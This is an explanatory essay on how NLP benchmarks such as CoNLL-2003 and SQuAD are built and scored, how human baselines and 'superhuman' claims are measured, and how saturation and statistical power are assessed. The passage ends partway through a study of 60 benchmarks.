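# Benchmark saturation in NLP and why new reading-comprehension datasets keep being needed

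## Benchmarks, named entity recognition and reading comprehension

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, including translation, search and question answering. Researchers compare their NLP systems on benchmarks, which are datasets with fixed training and test parts and a scoring rule. Because everyone uses the same texts and the same rule, two groups can compare their systems without seeing each other's code. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark.

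A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer tell them apart. Researchers who want to keep measuring progress must then find or build another test. They have done so many times in reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a given text. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) collected 57 tasks, nearly all of them from 2015 or later. In named entity recognition, the task of finding the names in a text, researchers instead kept returning to one benchmark from 2003.

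### Training, development and test parts

Most of these systems learn from examples. A benchmark's makers collect texts, add the correct answers, and split the examples into three parts. The system learns from the texts and answers in the training part. Its builders use the development part to make choices that training doesn't settle, such as how long to train or which of two designs to keep. The score reported in the paper comes from the test part.

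CoNLL-2003 is a named entity recognition benchmark made for a competition between sixteen systems. Its English half consists of Reuters news stories, with 946 articles for training, 216 for development and 231 for testing. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder separated the development and test data to keep participants from tuning their systems to the test (*Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*).

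Benchmarks hold back some questions because a system can memorise the ones it trains on, which makes its score on them misleading. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset for reading comprehension, gives a clear example. It describes a fairly simple statistical model with 180 million features, most of which recorded particular words or particular grammatical paths between words. The model scored 91.7 out of 100 on the training questions but only 51.0 on the development questions, which it had not seen. Without those two groups of features, it scored 33.9 and 35.8, so removing them closed the gap but also lowered the score on unseen questions.

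In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht describe the hope that the test set will act as a fresh sample, so that the error on it is a good estimate of the error on new data. This works as long as the system's builders make their choices without knowing the test results. If they change the system after seeing a test score and then test it again on the same data, the new score is no longer guaranteed to be a good estimate.

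A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their test scores. Stanford runs a strict one for SQuAD. It publishes the training and development data but keeps the test data secret, so teams submit their programs for Stanford to run. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) shows how quickly the rankings change. In a four-week competition among 162 student teams, the best entry scored 77.5, which would have ranked in the top three of the main leaderboard three months earlier.

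Other organisers publish the test questions and withhold the answers. Stanford's instructors did this in a later edition of the course, but most of their test questions came from SQuAD's public development part, so students could have looked up those answers. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2022) warned students that the test also contained some newly written questions with no public answers, on which anyone who cheated would do conspicuously worse. The competition site Kaggle also splits the test part in two. Competitors see their scores on one portion while the contest runs, and the other portion decides the final ranking.

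Many benchmarks have no such protection. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt writes that statisticians would lock the test set in a vault, whereas machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet for anyone to use.

### Named entity recognition

Named entity recognition (NER) means finding the names in a text and giving each one a type. CoNLL-2003 has four types: person (PER), organisation (ORG), location (LOC), and a miscellaneous class (MISC) for everything else, from "Italian" to "1000 Lakes Rally". The files hold one word per line with a tag beside it. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder give this sentence as their example:

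| U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORG | – | PER | – | – | LOC |

Counting correctly tagged words would be a poor way to score this, because most words in a news story belong to no name, and a system that found no names at all would still get most of them right. The score therefore counts whole names. Precision is the share of the names a system reports that are correct. Recall is the share of the names in the answer key that the system finds. A name counts only if it matches the key exactly, first word, last word and type. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

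F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The key for the sentence above has three names. Here is how three imaginary systems would fare on it:

| Names the system reports | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad (LOC) | 1/1 | 1/3 | 50.0 |
| U.N. (ORG), Baghdad (LOC) | 2/2 | 2/3 | 80.0 |
| U.N. (ORG), official Ekeus (PER), Baghdad (LOC) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 66.7 |

The first row shows why F1 uses the harmonic mean. An ordinary average of 100% and 33% would give this very cautious system 67, while F1 stays closer to the lower figure. The system in the last row found the person but included one word too many, and it scores below the system that missed him altogether. A misplaced boundary counts as two errors, a wrong name that lowers precision and a missing name that lowers recall. A system gets the same double penalty when its answer is right and the answer key is wrong.

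The organisers compute the published score over the whole test set instead of averaging scores for individual sentences. The English test set has 5,648 names, so each additional correct name raises recall by about 0.02 percentage points.

### Reading comprehension and its four formats

In reading comprehension, a system gets a passage and a question about it and must return the answer. Zeng and colleagues write this as a function, a = f(p, q), where p is the passage, q is the question and a is the answer. They add the condition that most native speakers should agree that the question concerns the passage and that the answer is correct and contains nothing irrelevant. Unlike question answering in general, the task requires the answer to be based on the specified text.

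Researchers usually sort reading-comprehension datasets by the form of the answer. In the span format, the system marks the start and end of a continuous stretch of the passage that answers the question. Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021), in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, give the example of a question about the American football player Rivera's team in Super Bowl XX, where the answer, "Chicago Bears", appears in the passage. In the fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, format, the question is a sentence with a gap. One example in their survey comes from a clinical report, where the system must complete a statement that a certain complaint is a "very rare complication of dengue". In the multiple-choice format, the system picks from listed answers. One question asks whose birthday it was, and the options are Jessie Bear's, no one's, Lion's and Tiger's. In the free-text format, the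 system writes the answer itself, and the words need not occur in the passage. In an example that Zeng and colleagues take from the DROP dataset, a painting sold for $16.3 million against an estimate of $12 million, and the question is how many dollars the difference was. The passage never mentions 4.3 million, so the system has to subtract.

These formats overlap. Zeng and colleagues found that 29 of their 57 tasks fitted more than one. In one dataset, a model reads a football report and fills in a missing name in a sentence by choosing between two players mentioned in the report, so the task is cloze, multiple choice and span at once. The format matters because it largely determines the scoring. Multiple-choice answers are right or wrong, so accuracy is enough, though blind guessing among four options gets 25% on average. Free text is the hardest to score automatically, because two good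 answers may share few words, and researchers often use word-overlap measures designed for translations and summaries.

### The construction of SQuAD

Rajpurkar and colleagues chose spans partly because they are easier to mark than free text. They also complained that no existing dataset was both good and large. MCTest, a set of stories with 2,640 multiple-choice questions, was too small to train the models of the day. The CNN/Daily Mail set had 1.4 million questions, but a program had produced them by blanking out names in news summaries, and they were not much like questions a reader would ask.

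SQuAD is built from 536 articles drawn at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of how prominently other pages link to a page. It uses only their paragraphs of 500 characters or more, 23,215 in all. The articles were split at random, 80% for training and 10% each for development and test, so that no test question would concern an article from the training set. Crowdworkers in the United States and Canada, hired online for small paid tasks, wrote up to five questions about each paragraph and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each one. They were paid $9 an hour and advised to spend four minutes on a paragraph. A reminder above every paragraph urged them to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting.

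The resulting dataset has 107,785 questions with answers. For each development and test question, the researchers collected at least two further answers from other workers, which also let them estimate a human score. For 2.6% of these questions, at least one of these workers indicated that the paragraph contained no answer.

Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 SQuAD development questions by hand according to the reasoning they required. In 64.1%, the question's grammar differed from that of the sentence containing the answer, and in 33.3% the two used synonyms. Only 13.6% required a reader to combine several sentences. In 6.1%, the researchers disagreed with the crowdworker's answer or thought the question had more than one answer. SQuAD therefore mostly tests whether a system can find the right sentence when it is worded differently from the question and extract the answer from it. Later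 papers mostly report scores on version 1.1, where the researchers found results similar to those on the original release. Version 2.0, from 2018, adds more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer.

### Scoring one answer

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match gives a system one point if its answer is identical to one in the key and zero otherwise. F1 gives partial credit using the same formula as in NER, but counts words within an answer instead of names within a corpus. Before computing either score, the official script converts both answers to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the", according to the documentation of AllenNLP's *squad*.

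One of the paper's sample passages explains how rain forms. A crowdworker asked "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" and marked "within a cloud", which the script reduces to two words, "within cloud". Some possible answers score as follows:

| System's answer | Words left after clean-up | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a cloud. | 2 | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 100 |
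| a cloud | 1 | 0 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 66.7 |
| ice crystals within a cloud | 4 | 0 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 66.7 |
| rain drops | 2 | 0 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0 |

Most people would accept "a cloud", but exact match scores it zero. Extra answers from other workers reduce this problem, because the system gets its best score over all the answers in the key. If a second worker had marked "a cloud", the answer in the second row would earn full marks on both measures. The reported figures are averages over all questions.

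Word-level F1 can also give a wrong answer too much credit. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the reference answer is "a cat in the garden" and the system answers "a dog in the garden". Once the articles are removed, two of the three words match, so the wrong answer gets an F1 of 66.7, the same score as the nearly correct answer "a cloud".

### Three things called overfitting

The statistical model that scored 91.7 on SQuAD's training questions and 51.0 on new ones was overfitting in the textbook sense, which a held-out test set exposes. Researchers also use "overfitting" for three other problems that a held-out test set may not reveal. Course slides from ML Foundations (2021) frame these as questions of whether a benchmark's results are reliable, whether they transfer to other test data, and whether they transfer to other learning problems.

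A system may work well only on the dataset it was trained on. SQuAD's training and test paragraphs come from the same sample of Wikipedia, and workers wrote the questions under the same instructions. A system can learn patterns that suit this material and then do badly on newspaper stories or product reviews. Such a difference between training and test texts is called distribution shift. Researchers check how well a system handles it by running the trained system, unchanged, on texts from other sources.

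Adaptive overfitting inflates a test score, and it can happen even when the kind of text stays the same. Suppose a hundred systems each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and all take the same 1,000-question test. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 83% by luck alone. If a researcher picks that system and publishes its score, about three points of it would disappear on new questions of the same kind. Scoring the chosen system on a fresh test set from the same source both measures this effect and corrects for it. The second, hidden portion of Kaggle's test data is such a set, and Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) used it to compare public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions.

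Years of work on SQuAD might also favour methods, such as network designs or training procedures, that have no advantage on other datasets. Testing a trained system on unfamiliar text cannot show whether this has happened. Researchers have to retrain each method from scratch on a second dataset and check whether the better method is still better. A system that loses ten points on unfamiliar text may still come from the best method available. Hardt reports that in image recognition, accuracy changed from one dataset to the next, even when the datasets were similar, while the ranking of methods stayed largely the same.

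## What a human-level score means

Researchers often judge a system's benchmark score against the human baseline, the score people get on the same test. Some call a system's performance superhuman when it exceeds that baseline. How much that claim means depends on how the benchmark's makers measured human performance. SQuAD is a good example because researchers have published several human scores for it.

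### How Stanford measured people on SQuAD

Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated SQuAD's human score from extra answers that crowdworkers gave to the development and test questions, so it does not represent any one reader. They suggested a pace of five questions in two minutes and paid $9 an hour, the same rate as for writing questions. Each question had at least three answers, including the question writer's own.

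The researchers then treated the second answer to each question as the human one and the others as the answer key. They scored the human answers as they would score a system's. The scores averaged 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1 over the whole test set.

Most of the mismatches were over how much text to include, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than over what the answer was. On the development questions, people scored 95.4 F1 when the answer was a person's name but only 82.4 when it was a verb phrase, probably because it is less clear where a verb phrase should begin and end.

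This method puts people at a disadvantage. For example, on the question about where water droplets collide with ice crystals, the question writer and a third worker might mark "within a cloud" while the second worker marks "a cloud". The second worker's answer counts as the human one, so the researchers compare it only with the other two answers, and it gets 66.7 F1 and no exact match. A system that answers "a cloud" gets full marks because the researchers compare its answer with all three.

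Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0 in *Know What You Don't Know*, where they wrote that scoring a single person's answer probably underestimates human accuracy. For the new version, they collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the majority answer. They also allowed a minute per question, two and a half times as long as before, and raised the pay to $10.50 an hour.

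Taking a majority vote can raise a human score considerably. If five people each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, because a confusing question misleads many readers at once, so the gain is usually smaller. Still, a typical member of the panel would score lower than the majority vote.

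### Why the published human scores differ

In 2016, researchers at the company Maluuba measured people on SQuAD again while building a dataset of their own from CNN articles. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, got a much lower figure than Stanford had. Here are the published human scores for the original SQuAD, without the unanswerable questions of version 2.0:

| Source | Questions | Who answered | Exact match | F1 |
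|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajpurkar and colleagues | Version 1.0, test | One crowdworker per question | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues | Version 1.0, development | One crowdworker per question | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| Stanford's leaderboard | Version 1.1, test | One crowdworker per question | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Trischler and colleagues | 1,000 development questions | Four English speakers | 65.0 | 80.7 |

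The first two rows come from the same paper and procedure, yet differ by 3.7 points of F1. The paper's statistical model scored 51.0 on both sets, so the test questions were not obviously harder. Each set covers fewer than fifty articles, and workers answered a whole article at a time, so a few careless or unusually careful workers may have shifted the average.

Nobody seems to have explained the rise in the human score from 86.8 to 91.2. The leaderboard attributes 91.2 to the 2016 paper, which reported 86.8. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang repeated 91.2 in 2018 without comment, and still described it as one person's score. The change from version 1.0 to 1.1 is not an obvious cause, since systems scored similarly on both.

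The 80.7 is easier to explain. Trischler and colleagues used development questions, so the comparable Stanford figure is 90.5. Their four readers were also scored against a different key, the second group of crowdworkers' answers. A reader whose phrasing differed from that group's lost points even if the answer was right. Trischler and colleagues gave "1996" and "in 1996" as an example of two equally good answers and put the F1 for that pair at 50, although the SQuAD formula gives 66.7.

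The NewsQA researchers measured human performance on SQuAD again because they wanted to know whether NewsQA was harder, which meant having the same people take both tests in the same way. These readers scored 69.4 F1 on NewsQA, 19.8 points above the researchers' own system. On SQuAD the gap between people and that system was 9.8 points, which suggested that NewsQA left more room for progress. Had the researchers used Stanford's human score of 90.5 for SQuAD instead, the gap there would have been 19.6 points, and the two datasets would have seemed to leave about the same room for progress.

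### How quickly systems passed the baseline

According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, it took 25 months to get from the first recorded score on SQuAD 1.1, 67.75 in August 2016, to the first score above the human 91.22, in September 2018. On SQuAD 2.0, reaching that point took only 10 months, from 66.3 in May 2018 to 89.47 in March 2019. Older benchmarks took much longer. Sebastian Ruder's 2021 essay *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* puts the time to superhuman scores at more than 15 years for both MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Switchboard, a speech-recognition test.

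These dates depend on the choice of baseline and measure. On 6 March 2018, QANet, a system from Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon University, scored 82.7 for exact match and 89.0 for F1 on SQuAD 1.1. Its exact-match score was above the leaderboard's human score. Its F1 was above the human F1 in the original paper's abstract but 2.2 points below the leaderboard's human F1. Systems reached the leaderboard's human F1 about half a year later, when Microsoft's nlnet came within 0.02 points of it on 9 September and passed it on 26 September.

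The margin on SQuAD 2.0 was just as thin. The entry that passed the human F1 of 89.452 in March 2019 scored 89.474, a difference of about two questions on a test of 8,862. That entry was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. No single model on the leaderboard beat the human F1 until July 2019, when Facebook's RoBERTa scored 89.8.

By then, other researchers were repeating the human scores without the details of how Stanford had obtained them. *ReviewQA* (Grail and Perez, 2018) noted that four systems had already passed the human exact-match score, which it gave as 82.304 and attributed to the original paper. That figure came from the leaderboard, and the original paper's was 77.0. The AI Index report described the human test as multiple choice, although the workers had to find and mark the answers in the text.

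### Objections to claims of superhuman understanding

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding), Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argued that comparisons between human and system scores cannot support the claims researchers base on them. They found that the human baseline ranked 30th on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard and 8th on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks with a single overall score. On six of those ten tasks, at least one of the five best systems beat people.

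One of the main complaints about human-level scores is that people and systems often answered different questions. Systems took the full SuperGLUE test sets, while for most tasks the human score came from a random 100 questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, these made up about 3% of the test. People got 89.0% right, and the best of five systems got 92.4%. With 100 questions, sampling error alone gives the human score a range of roughly 83% to 95%, so this result cannot show that the system was better than the people.

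Pay also varied widely. The makers of SuperGLUE paid $23.75 an hour for the tasks they measured themselves. The baseline for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task in the same collection, came from workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay could be one reason people scored below the systems on ReCoRD. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the pay.

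Some answer keys also contain mistakes. One SuperGLUE question asks what factors cause changes in the motion of a moving object, and its key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A reader who gives both answers the same verdict is marked wrong on one, whereas a system may pick up patterns in the training data that happen to match the key. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang checked 100 development questions labeled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7% had answers.

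Their remaining objection is to the word "understanding". People can usually explain their answers, so Declerck and colleagues think a system should also have to give a sound explanation before anyone credits it with human-level understanding. They add that systems' explanations often do not reflect how the systems reached their answers. Better-paid annotators and an answer key with fewer errors would not meet this objection, because it applies to any test that scores only answers.

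Most of the other faults lower the human score, so fixing them would probably shrink the systems' lead and might reverse it on some tasks. But some choices raised the human score. For most of its tasks, SuperGLUE used only workers who did at least as well as the median worker in a training round, then took the majority vote of five, so its "human" score comes from a panel of above-average workers. Declerck and colleagues acknowledge that without properly designed tests, nobody can claim that people are still better either.

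### Proposals for reporting human baselines

Declerck and colleagues want benchmark makers to train and pay annotators properly, and to state how many they hired, how they recruited them and how they combined the answers. They also ask them to publish every individual answer. Anyone could then compute the human score another way, such as by using a vote instead of one person's answer, without running the test again.

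Kevin Wei and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that human baselines need more rigour and openness, and drew up a checklist for researchers who measure and report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers must also describe the test conditions, including the resources available to participants, and any differences between the human test and the system's. A developer without a human baseline must explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of reference.

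The original SQuAD paper meets part of this standard. It reports the workers' pay and pace, but not how many people produced the baseline or that systems are scored against one more reference answer than humans are. Papers on many newer benchmarks report less. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the papers behind 101 benchmarks for systems that process both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the test takers.

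### What a rough baseline is good for

In their survey of reading-comprehension datasets, Dzendzik and colleagues defend human scores as a practical guide. A human score gives some idea of how hard the questions are, and a large gap between people and systems can direct researchers to neglected datasets. As of September 2021, the best system on RecipeQA, a dataset of cooking instructions, scored 29.1, while people scored 73.6. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several places, the best system scored 83.6 and people scored 96.4.

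Researchers can often use rough human baselines to find datasets where systems are far behind people, but not to decide when systems have caught up. The two human measurements on SQuAD's development questions differ by about 10 points. If other datasets have similar uncertainty, the 44-point gap on RecipeQA would remain after almost any change in how human performance is measured, but the 13-point gap on HotpotQA might shrink to very little.

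In his essay, Ruder suggests that researchers maintain a changing collection of datasets on which systems have not reached human performance, and remove a dataset or give it less weight once they do. This is difficult to apply because the result depends on which human score is used. With 80.7 as its human score, SQuAD would have left the collection well before September 2018. The system that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang used as a reference scored 81.0 on the SQuAD 1.1 test even without its strongest component, although the 80.7 comes from the development questions.

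The choice of people matters even more in some datasets. RACE consists of questions from English exams in Chinese schools. Dzendzik and colleagues list two human scores for it, 73.3 for crowdworkers and 94.5 for the dataset's authors. By 2023, according to Declerck and colleagues, the best system was almost 20 points above the human baseline, which put it far above the crowdworkers but still below the authors. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, uses the exam's pass mark of 60% in place of a human score, so Dzendzik and colleagues list it as solved even though the best system got only 75.3% right.

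### What a system shows by passing the baseline

A system that beats the human score on SQuAD has matched the answer key more closely than the crowdworkers did under the conditions Stanford set. This is an achievement, because the system must find the right part of a paragraph nearly every time for questions of this kind. In the 2016 SQuAD paper, the best system fell 36 points short of the human score.

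Part of the lead probably comes from learning the habits of the people who wrote the answer key. The workers whose answers set the human score had a page of instructions, while a system trained on SQuAD 1.1 sees 87,599 questions with the answers that similar workers chose. From these it can learn how much of a phrase workers usually mark. The final scores fit this explanation, since the best system on the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard beats people by 4.5 points on F1 but by 8.3 on exact match, which gives no credit for an answer with one word too many.

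In 2016, Trischler and colleagues reported that their system did much worse than people on SQuAD overall, but better than people on questions that were ambiguous or that the passage didn't give enough information to answer. Careful reading cannot settle the answers to such questions, so a high score on them is weak evidence of comprehension. Ruder, citing work by Bowman and Dahl, notes in his essay that a system may also reach a superhuman score by exploiting clues about where annotators disagree.

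Systems can keep improving after they pass the human score. After systems passed people on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018, the best F1 rose from 91.7 to 95.7 by July 2021. On SQuAD 2.0 it rose from 89.5 to 93.2. Researchers could still use the leaderboards to separate better systems from worse ones for almost three years on SQuAD 1.1 and more than two on SQuAD 2.0. A benchmark can therefore remain unsaturated after systems pass the human score, and researchers can check for saturation without any human score.

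## When scores no longer separate the best systems

One such check needs only the scores on a public leaderboard. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best systems' scores are so close that the differences could be due to chance, and the top score is near the highest the benchmark allows. When only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated.

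Stagnation can end. In slides that share the paper's title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, where systems' scores stopped clustering after a breakthrough in system design. A saturated benchmark cannot recover this way because systems have almost nothing left to gain on it.

The definition leaves out human scores because many benchmarks have no reliable human baseline, and systems can pass one without the benchmark being saturated, as happened with SQuAD. The ceiling is harder to leave out. A perfect score may be out of reach because the answer key contains mistakes, which take a lot of checking by hand to find. Akhtar and colleagues therefore use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. The leading system has then always reached the ceiling, so the second condition can never fail. Their number measures only how closely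 the best systems cluster, and a high value can mean either saturation or stagnation, which they accept are often hard to tell apart in practice.

### The saturation index

The calculation uses the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, both as fractions, so that 95% becomes 0.95. It begins with an estimate of how much each score depends on luck. A system that scores s on a test of n questions would score slightly differently on n new questions of the same kind. The usual formula for the typical size of that difference, the standard error, is

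SE(s) = √( s × (1 − s) / n )

Akhtar and colleagues put the square root of n in place of n and call it the effective test size. The remaining steps combine the two standard errors, divide the gap between the scores by the result, and turn the ratio into a number between 0 and 1:

SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth systems tie, 0.37 when the gap between them is one standard error, and 0.02 when it is two. Akhtar and colleagues label values of 0.9 or more very high and values from 0.7 to 0.9 high. They count a benchmark in either group as saturated, which means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. They label lower values moderate (from 0.3), low (from 0.01) or very low.

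Suppose the best system on a 10,000-question test scores 95% and the fifth scores 94%. The square root of 10,000 is 100. The table works through the steps with that effective size, and then again with the real number of questions:

| Step | Test size taken as 100 | Test size taken as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the 95% score | 2.18 points | 0.218 points |
| Standard error of the 94% score | 2.37 points | 0.237 points |
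| Standard error of the gap | 3.22 points | 0.322 points |
| R | 0.31 | 3.10 |
| Index | 0.91 (very high) | 0.00007 (very low) |

The same two scores put the benchmark at opposite ends of the scale, depending on the column. By ordinary statistical standards, the right-hand column describes it better, because the first system answered 100 more questions correctly than the fifth, and a gap of 3.1 standard errors would rarely arise by chance.

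### Why the square root matters

Akhtar and colleagues took the square root of the number of questions to keep test size from influencing the index too strongly, but they don't derive this choice from an account of where the errors come from. There is a reasonable case for adding something to the standard error, because leaderboards differ in how they prompt and score systems, and some of that variation would remain however many questions a test had. But the square root multiplies the standard error by more on larger tests, by 4.7 with 500 questions and by 10 with 10,000, although luck affects the score less on the larger test.

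The paper works through five real benchmarks. Here are their published values beside the ones the same formula gives with the full number of questions:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.09 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
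| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.0001 (very low) |

The five stay in the same order, but each changes category, and only LiveBench still counts as saturated. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by how close their top scores are than for deciding how many are saturated.

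The square root also affects the paper's separate test of whether the top systems are statistically alike, which counts them as alike if the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the square root enlarges the standard error, so the gap is only 1.23 standard errors. Five systems spread over 11.4 points would therefore count as alike, even though the paper describes this benchmark as strongly discriminating. If the standard error is computed with the full 2,500 questions, the gap is almost nine standard errors.

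LiveBench has the highest index of the five, 0.99, but its best systems scored only about 79%, so the paper describes it as stagnated. Someone who saw only the index might think the benchmark was solved.

### Comparing systems on the same questions

Even with the full number of questions, the formula probably overstates the error, because it treats the two systems' scores as independent. Both systems answer the same questions, and systems with similar scores tend to fail on the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models question by question. His rule of thumb for many benchmarks is that the gap between two scores has about the same standard error as a single score. In the worked example, this is a little over 0.2 points, so the one-point gap is more than four standard errors.

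How strongly a small lead suggests that one system is better depends partly on how many questions only one of the two systems gets right. Suppose two systems score 95% and 94% on 10,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the 95% system would be right alone on 570 questions and the 94% system on 470. If they mostly failed on the same questions, the counts might be 300 and 200. The lead is 100 questions either way, but it is stronger evidence when the systems differ on 500 questions than when they differ on 1,040.

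The five systems answered between 491 and 496 of the 500 MATH-500 questions correctly, which is the one-point gap in the table. Wang's rule gives a standard error of roughly half a point, so the gap is about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a difference in skill. MATH-500 therefore looks close to saturated under both Wang's method and the index, and LiveCodeBench does not.

Wang also found that having each system answer every question several times removes some of the uncertainty. A language model may give a different answer each time, and on most of the benchmarks he studied, this variation was larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, researchers comparing two models that each solve about half of the problems need a gap of 11 points to rule out chance if they don't pair the models' answers question by question.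 Pairing the answers reduces this gap to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. A benchmark that seems unable to separate the best systems may therefore do so again without new questions, provided that their scores are not already close to the maximum.

Akhtar and colleagues could not judge gaps between models without assuming an effective test size, because the leaderboards published only total scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers publish the standard error of each score and, when they compare several models, the pairwise differences and their standard errors. Readers could then judge a gap without that assumption.

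### How many questions a test needs

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated how large a real improvement has to be for a test of a given size to detect it at least 80% of the time, using the standard threshold for statistical significance. They used past results to estimate how often a new system would agree with the best existing one, and simulated many comparisons. Some of their estimates, for the best systems of May 2020, are below. The first three tests and the last belong to GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks.

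| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable gain | Average gain over baseline in record claims | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points | 94.5% |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 92.0% |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 97.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 | 90.7% |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 91.0% |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed gain was much smaller than the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past improvements they collected came from comparisons with adequate power, and that about half would have been statistically significant if tested. When a small test does produce a significant result, the measured gain tends to be too large, because only unusually large measured gains pass the threshold.

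SQuAD 2.0 was better able to separate systems. The first system to pass its human F1 did so by about two questions, far less than the 0.56 points that Card and colleagues thought detectable, but the leaderboard later rose by almost four points, well above that threshold. The comparison is rough because Card and colleagues' method counts answers as right or wrong, while F1 gives partial credit. The saturation index would apply a much stricter standard. With accuracies around 90.7%, it would label SQuAD 2.0 saturated whenever the first and fifth systems were less than about 2.5 points apart, which is more than four times the difference that Card and colleagues thought detectable.

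Improvements become harder to detect as scores rise. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that going from 98% to 98.1% removes one error in twenty, just as going from 80% to 81% does. They say the smaller step takes a hundred times as much test data to detect, which is probably too high. A gap one-tenth the size does require a hundred times as many questions if nothing else changes, but scores near 98% also vary less by chance, and the standard-error formula gives a factor of about 12. If 5,000 questions are enough at 80%, a test at 98% would still need around 60,000.

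The number of useful questions matters as well as the total. A question that every system gets right, such as one asking for the capital of Poland, cannot separate them, and neither can one that they all get wrong. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, simulated tests with different shares of useful questions. Separating two systems with 95% confidence took 2,500 questions when all of them were useful, and 15,000 when three quarters were too easy, too hard or wrongly marked.

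Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts numbers on this. In its three-parameter version, the chance that a system with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply it separates weaker from stronger systems, and γ is the chance of guessing right. Take two strong systems with abilities 3 and 4, and set α to 1 and γ to 0. On an easy question with difficulty −1, their chances are 98.2% and 99.3%, about one point apart. With difficulty 3.5 they are 38% and 62%. As systems improve, more and more of a fixed test's questions become like the first.

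*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) applied this model to a range of language benchmarks and found that SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA were among those with the hardest questions. It also found that marking a span in a passage was an effective format for telling strong systems from weak ones. That is good evidence for the format, but such a test can still fail to separate the two or three best systems.

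### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues calculated their index for 60 text-only benchmarks. They began with 190 that appeared in 61 reports by large AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025. Most of the benchmarks they kept had appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, and they added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The 60 include SQuAD, SuperGLUE, RACE and DROP.

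Twenty-nine of the 60 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The researchers then examined which properties went with a high index.

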